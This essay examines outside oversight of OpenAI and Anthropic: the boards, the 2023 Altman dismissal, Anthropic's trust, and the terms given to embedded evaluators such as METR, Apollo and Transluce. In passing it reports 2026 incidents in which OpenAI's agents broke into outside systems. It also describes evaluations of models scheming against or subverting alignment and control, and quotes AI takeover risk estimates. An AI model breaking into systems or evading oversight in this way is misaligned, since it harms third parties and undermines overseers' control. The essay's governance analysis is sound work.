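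Anthropic has also consulted people whom technology companies have rarely asked for advice. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. It said it had sought comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic invited about fifteen Christian leaders to San Francisco in March for two days to discuss Claude's moral development, including how it should respond to people who are grieving.

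Consultations of this kind could have real influence, because Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and changing a paragraph can affect how Claude behaves in a very large number of conversations. Anthropic also had less reason to have made up its mind about the questions the guests discussed than OpenAI had about a product with a launch date. But Anthropic chose the guests, and a theologian who thought that no company should form a machine's conscience would probably have been less useful to it than one who wanted to help.

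Anthropic could fairly easily show how much such guests change by publishing the draft they saw, their comments if they agreed, and the final text. Readers could then see which objections led to revisions. Anthropic's staff might have made the same revisions anyway, but if a comment contradicted the draft and then appeared in the final version, that would be hard to explain except by the guest's influence.

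## Outsiders given a vote: the OpenAI boards and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's well-being council could advise against adult mode but could not stop the launch. Directors have more power, because a majority of them can dismiss the chief executive. People known for their concern about AI safety have sat on OpenAI's board on and off since 2017, and outside trustees at Anthropic have had the right to elect directors since 2023. Outside directors have voted to remove a chief executive once, at OpenAI in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

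### What each body can block

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and one for the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation owns 26% of the company but appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which means its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In September 2026 nine people, including Altman, sat on both boards, according to a reader's summary under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If the Foundation overruled the company's board, most of the Foundation's directors would therefore be overruling a board they also sat on.

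Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. They have no such veto over releases, and the directors make the decisions. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions by the board, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

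### The seat that came with a grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the OpenAI board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk, so it wanted to be close enough to help shape OpenAI's approach. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research and more analysis of future policy problems.

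Open Philanthropy also disclosed its existing ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before Open Philanthropy published it.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have been getting the endorsement of a funder that cared about AI safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI got the endorsement, but it doesn't seem to have set out to buy one. It had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger deal. One account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion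 on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Altman's attitude as closer to a friendly invitation than a sale.

Open Philanthropy had promised to ask, when the grant ended, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The best public answer comes from a commenter in the same discussion, who wrote that influence on a board is hard to establish, and that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. While he was a director, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Nobody outside knows what he said about either decision, or whether the terms would have been worse without him.

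Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several colleagues launched Anthropic. Helen Toner became a director that September. She worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Altman praised her "emphasis on safety" in the announcement by OpenAI (2021).

### November 2023

In October 2023 Toner and two Georgetown colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. *Decoding Intentions* described Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its chatbot Claude as a sign of restraint, and linked the release of ChatGPT to a rush among rivals. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to colleagues that the paper was damaging at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot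 of weight. Toner defended it as academic work.

Most companies would object, as Altman did, if a director publicly compared them unfavourably with a competitor. But OpenAI had recruited Toner for her judgement on this subject. According to Toner, Altman responded by misleading other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told the New Yorker that he accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

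On 17 November four of the six directors voted to remove Altman: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. They announced only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, who lost his place as chairman, quit the same day, as he recounts in The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026).

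The directors had the legal power to do this, but their decision did not last. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on, with Bret Taylor, a software executive, as the new chairman and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as the third director. Fortune (2023) noted that Summers had said earlier that year there was "no doubt" that AI would eventually bring very large benefits.

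Toner gave the fullest account of the directors' reasons in a 2024 podcast interview. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a 2026 account by journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of a call after the firing. In their account, the board pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality," according to people on the call. Altman doesn't recall saying this but hasn't denied it.

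OpenAI's new board relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose conclusions OpenAI summarised in March 2024. The reviewers found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced the result. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers weighed Toner's examples.

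The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Toner's main complaint was that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, which is a breakdown of trust. The accounts disagree mainly over whether that was enough to dismiss him. The breakdown was serious for directors whose job was to oversee a company building dangerous technology, even if no particular product was unsafe, because they could not have known whether one was.

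The outsiders also depended on an insider, Sutskever. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors, so the vote would have tied at three each if he had sided with them. Once he changed his mind, the outside directors faced opposition from nearly the whole company without the support of the scientist whose opinion its staff would have respected most. They had also explained their decision so briefly that employees and investors had little reason to take their side.

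### The safety committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its four directors included Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat.

That changed in September 2024, when Altman left the committee, Carnegie Mellon University machine-learning professor Zico Kolter became its chair, and it gained the power to delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The agreement with California's attorney general made that power harder to take away.

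In November 2025, 80,000 Hours interviewed Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, and headed one part of the interview "The Safety and Security Committee has teeth — will it use them?" Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has used its powers. That same month, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted or modified a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. Kolter had made no public comment on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, according to a TechCrunch story reprinted by Ammon News as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

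Secrecy about unreleased products is reasonable, but the committee could publish counts of the releases it has reviewed and delayed without identifying any of them. Without those counts, the public can't tell a committee that has stopped several bad launches from one that has approved everything.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and was one of Anthropic's first five trustees before moving to the US government in 2024.

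He has a vote on the Foundation's board, where the LessWrong summary implies he is one of eleven directors, and a seat on the Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation's notice, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help in testing every company's models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

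In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that by joining he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they could verify from outside.

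Two months later he was blunter. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Among his reasons was the wave of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He added that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He expected fixing this to take months, perhaps a year. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views.

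Critics on LessWrong had expected the board seat to keep Christiano quiet. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano, "to behave in low-integrity ways", and stopped working with Constellation, the research centre where METR works, over the appointment. Others pointed to a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI that Christiano had signed when he left in 2021 and had never mentioned publicly. He confirmed that he had signed it and said he held no OpenAI equity. One person who had pressed him on this found his explanation reasonable. Another noted that, as a director, he was writing in a softer tone than he otherwise would have.

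His defenders answered that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and accept being less outspoken in public, while others stay independent. One of them thought his statement was stark by his earlier standards, even if being a director had softened it.

Since then the evidence has favoured the defenders on one point. A director who publicly tells his own company to stop some of its central research, and names its security failures, has kept his freedom to criticise. It is less clear whether he has gained influence. He would not tell Patel where anyone at OpenAI stood on a pause, so the public doesn't know whether he has persuaded any colleagues.

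His formal power also only partly addresses his worries. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, while the danger he describes comes from research and theft that happen before any release. Security is part of the committee's remit, so he could press for better protection. But he has only one vote, and if the committee wanted to slow OpenAI's research, it would probably need the support of the full board, most of whose members also direct the company.

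The company has also been adding other kinds of directors. In July 2026 the heads of the digital bank Nubank and the financial company BNY joined both boards, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Unlike Christiano, they have a vote on the company's board.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic designed its trust to deal with a weakness in ordinary companies. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, but members of the public whom a company harms usually can't. The plan was for a majority of Anthropic's directors to answer to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said the trust would probably not intervene in everyday decisions, but might make sure leaders checked future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

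Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, but trustees now elect their successors. They serve one-year terms. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained of the original five. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one seat was empty.

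The trust is publicly known to have used its main power only to appoint directors. In 2026 it chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that this gave the trust's appointees a majority on the board. The other three of the board's seven members were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. Anthropic has not announced any dispute with the trust, or that the trust has removed a director.

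Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its appointments support this. Besides Narasimhan, the trust has appointed Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, who founded technology companies, and Chris Liddell, a former finance executive and White House official. They may well be cautious, and Narasimhan's experience running a regulated drug company is useful in this job. But none of them has spent a career on the risks the trust exists to guard against, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain those risks.

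Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and left later that year to become the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, according to Anthropic. At OpenAI, Fidji Simo similarly moved from director to senior executive in 2025. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, but the rule against financial stakes doesn't cover the prospect of a senior job at the company, which a cooling-off period would address.

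The biggest change of 2026 was to the founders' voting power. In August The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they would get extra votes for the first time, to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. The founders' share expires if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days, Lichtenberg reported, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

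Investors therefore have little chance of taking control. This matters because, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic is likely to spend its first years as a listed company asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars. If the founders care more about safety than the average shareholder does, their share also protects the mission.

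It does much less to protect the trust from the founders. Anthropic had said from the start that, because the structure was an experiment, large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the company for not publishing how this would work. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If this reading is right, Anthropic's charter gives them a power close to the one OpenAI's staff gained in 2023 by threatening to leave.

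### Staff, investors and information

A vote to dismiss a chief executive has little force if the staff will leave too. AI labs are unusually vulnerable to this because much of their value lies in a few hundred researchers whom competitors would hire at once. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if their directors tried to remove Dario Amodei. But many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its stated concern for safety, and some would probably side with the trust if it could show that the founders had abandoned that concern. The trust would have to explain its reasons to them, which OpenAI's directors largely did not do with their own staff.

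Investors gain leverage whenever a lab needs more money, and outside directors have nothing comparable to offer or withhold. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can partly make up for this by holding the company to its commitments, as they did over its restructuring, even if every investor objects. No public official backs Anthropic's trust in the same way, though its trustees could presumably go to court.

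Information may be the easiest of the three to fix. The directors who learned of ChatGPT from Twitter had no independent source inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee will have one in Transluce. One LessWrong reader asked Christiano whether the board could hire safety researchers who worked for the Foundation, not the company. Anthropic's trustees could use similar help, since at least two of the four run other organisations.

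Better information would also make the committee's choices easier to judge, if outsiders could see them. Suppose Transluce reports a serious danger in a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Kolter, Christiano and their colleagues could not say they hadn't been told, as the 2023 directors could. But neither Transluce nor the committee would publish the finding, so the public might never learn that the committee had a decision to make.

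## Evaluators working inside the labs

In autumn 2022, OpenAI let Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, join a group of outsiders looking for dangers in GPT-4 before its release. According to his account, which he gave in November 2023 just after the board dismissed Altman, the version he used had almost no safeguards and would help with nearly anything. He thought the testing was too limited for such a capable model, and the staff in charge would not tell him how they planned to control it. He asked a few friends in AI safety for advice and then contacted an OpenAI director, who had not yet tried GPT-4. Soon afterwards, OpenAI dropped him from the group, saying he had been indiscreet, and he lost access to the model.

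This is Labenz's account. He did discuss a secret product with people outside the company, and a company can reasonably drop a tester for that. But he had no agreed way to raise a serious concern, and OpenAI could end his access as soon as he raised one. The director lost a source of information that didn't pass through OpenAI's management.

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of original maths problems of which the best models then solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter. Epoch disclosed only around that date that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until about the time of o3's launch, and that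 Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. Still, someone reading about o3's score on the day it was announced could easily have missed that OpenAI had paid for the test and had seen most of the answers. The secrecy probably did more damage than the funding, because readers can allow for a sponsor they know about.

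### Testing by permission

OpenAI's contracts with its outside testers imposed similar secrecy, according to extracts the company published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers could use their findings in research only if OpenAI had approved the text in writing. The contracts also treated the testers' own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester with an unfavourable result therefore needed OpenAI's permission to publish it and, on a strict reading, could not tell anyone which clause required this.

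OpenAI gave some testers versions of models without safeguards, or let them read raw chains of thought, but it said it reviewed testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It named three testers, including METR, that had published work on its models after such a review. It offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

One extract let researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if it was based on the version of a model that OpenAI had released to everyone. A tester could therefore, in principle, repeat an experiment after the launch and publish the result. This would not have helped Labenz, because OpenAI never publicly released the version of GPT-4 that alarmed him.

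OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these clauses. But the right to block conclusions remained in place at least half a year after the post, when METR was still warning readers about it in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

METR published the results of the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring on 26 March 2026. The test was narrow, and it changed where an evaluator could work more than what the evaluator could ask about.

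That spring METR was also reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. In one, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) read the report and non-public material from Anthropic, and wrote in May that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion." METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its judgement had changed.

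Three months later Anthropic let METR in for a much longer assessment. A lab that punished bad reviews would not have done that, so this is some of the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a lab and keep its access. But it is only one case, and Anthropic was promoting outside evaluation at the time, so it would have looked foolish shutting out the best-known critic working inside it.

The investigation at OpenAI that summer was more urgent, and the evaluators had worse access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site after the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the model involved. OpenAI had restricted it from research use, so many of the company's own staff may not have been able to query it either. OpenAI could also redact the report.

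The investigators tried to make up for this by showing as much of their reasoning as they could. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, described how they did it in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). The August report had an appendix on methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. Cotra nevertheless thought that a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators could. That seems fair for the evidence in the report, but careful reading can't compensate for evidence that the investigators never saw.

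### The September pledges

In September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the industry should slow down. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he wanted every frontier company to give a team of outsiders, "such as METR", ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared its members to the supervisors regulators place in banks. He said Anthropic would start immediately, whatever its competitors did.

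Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". This was a large concession compared with the 2025 contracts, under which OpenAI approved each publication in writing.

Gyges rejected the comparison with banks, objecting that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and that METR doesn't have enough staff for the job. The staffing objection is hard to dismiss. Even a very good team of six can follow only a small part of what a company of thousands is doing, and a pledge of access doesn't add evaluators.

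Anthropic responded to the shortage by hiring Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead it, testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It would pay Accenture directly, although it thought pooled or government money would be better.

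Accenture is also a customer and, as Stanciuc noted, runs Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code. A big customer has a reason to want a safe product, and Accenture has enough other clients that it doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive. But it has already chosen Claude for its own business, and an unfavourable report would raise awkward questions about that decision. A financial auditor would try hard to keep buying a company's product separate from vouching for its safety.

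Evaluators disagreed with some of the talk about verification. Cotra argued that the companies' safety claims were too vague to verify or disprove, and that investigators should spend their time producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what worked, which is hard to do through private channels, and scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated properly, and a lab could more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

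Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, it argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted much less.

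### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI fired three researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

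Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something through a channel the rules forbid. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in those rules, since a lab that can't control what information gets out will be less willing to let evaluators in. But if the rules were vague, or if colleagues had done the same thing without trouble, the dismissals would look much more like a reprisal. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know what the researchers passed on, what the policy said at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

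The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee who gets a delicate question from an evaluator now has a reason to ask a manager before answering. Evaluators rely on such conversations to learn which records exist and what to request. If staff become more guarded, evaluators will get fewer leads, but they won't have a refusal to report, as they would if the company had turned down a formal request.

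METR continued to work with OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it reported on an exercise in which two researchers, one of them from Redwood, had spent three weeks with deep access to the company's systems. In November OpenAI announced further work with METR.

### The argument over what evaluators may publish

Four days after the dismissals, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The story relied on two people familiar with the discussions. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch embedded teams work and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time.

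The report describes what the labs asked for during a negotiation, which isn't necessarily what they got. Even so, those requests are hard to reconcile with pledges the labs had made a month earlier to give up editorial control.

Theft is a reasonable fear, and both measures would reduce the risk, but they would also make the evaluators' work harder. An engineer is unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague takes notes, especially after October's dismissals. A ban on working at two labs would be worst for the organisations with the most experience. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have to choose one if the ban applied to whole organisations. If it applied only to individuals, METR would need separate teams, and nobody on either team could compare the two companies from experience.

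Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk is sometimes what the lab regards as its most valuable intellectual property. Better drafting won't remove this problem. If a new training method makes models more capable very quickly, that speed is a safety concern, but it may be impossible to give good evidence of it without revealing something about the method, which is a trade secret.

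Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that the METR team had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It added that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

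Anthropic also listed what it thought evaluators needed, including independence, which meant owning no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements, but its team uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, and the evaluation would stop if Anthropic withdrew them. An embedded evaluator can hardly avoid some operational dependence, so the standard is either a little too strict or a reason for someone other than the lab to guarantee access.

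Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to an EconoTimes account of a TechCrunch story. Others often cannot repeat an embedded evaluator's findings, so the evidence the lab lets the evaluator publish matters more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first long assessment under these newer arrangements came out on 5 November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

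The work began a month before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic was already giving METR deep access when he pledged it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also described access beyond what METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models.

METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain and said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

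METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers could therefore see the conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to leave out.

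Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and told readers they had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

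Anthropic's reason is good on both safety and commercial grounds. Anyone who worries that AI is developing too fast should not want every lab to learn how the fastest one works so quickly. But the result is a verdict that outsiders can't check, which is close to what Cotra had warned against six weeks earlier. Showing the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government body, under the same secrecy, would have let someone test METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors. Readers would still have had to trust somebody, but they would not have depended on one organisation's reading of ambiguous data.

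### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI named its four embedded assessors. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, they would get some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed. These included unfinished models, source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they would examine whether models, during training, testing and internal use, try to undermine the methods used to align and control them. It will publish two reports, including an account of the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo has previously stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming, so it knows the subject unusually well, but some readers may wonder how freely it will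 judge training methods that it has already helped OpenAI to study.

METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR agreed on the run, and METR will set its own priorities within it. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

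Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, differs from the other three because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but its staff know that the lab once wanted to buy them, so they have more to gain from its good opinion than METR does. OpenAI would have been clearer if it had called Goodfire a supplier and kept the word "assessor" for the others.

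Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It will see a handful of models, many transcripts and some of the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

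Transluce's 2026 contract with OpenAI also gives it an agreed way to escalate disputes. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. Labenz had no such agreement, and OpenAI dropped him as a tester in 2022 after he went to a director on his own initiative.

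The pilot gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised. NPR called it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access in his pledge. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but noted that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from the stronger promise, and hoped he was wrong. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

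OpenAI can reply that a pilot is supposed to be limited, and that it plans a fuller assessment with Transluce early in 2027. The access it gives evaluators then would be a good test of the two readings. Wider access would mean the pilot was a step towards the pledge, and the same terms would mean Mowshowitz was right.

### The terms side by side

The table leaves out Goodfire because its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Accenture's row has little detail because its agreement came before anyone had set standards for reporting.

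| Agreement | Payment | Scope | Talking to staff | Redaction | Right to explain redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testers, 2025 | Offered to all; some declined | Testing models, reviewing OpenAI's methods, expert trials | Not in the published terms | OpenAI approved the whole text in writing | None in the published extracts; the terms were confidential |
| Accenture at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Anthropic pays directly | Testing models and safeguards, assessing alignment | Embedded evaluators are meant to speak directly to employees | No standard yet | No standard yet |
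| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | None; free tokens | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | About fifteen interviews | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on the missing evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Unclear | Whether models subvert control in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI must approve the employee or take part; it must also attest to what they say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including when OpenAI declines to attest |
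| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | METR charges labs nothing | One large training run; perhaps a second test of monitoring | Under OpenAI's rules on attestation | Unclear | METR's policy is to disclose them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not among the listed terms | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models | Yes, if the limits meaningfully affected its conclusions |

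The biggest change since 2025 is in the last column. An evaluator that can't publish the evidence can still give readers a reason to press the lab for more if it is allowed to say that something is missing and how much it matters. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential. They have already hurt the labs, because most coverage of METR's November assessment led with the redactions as well as the speed.

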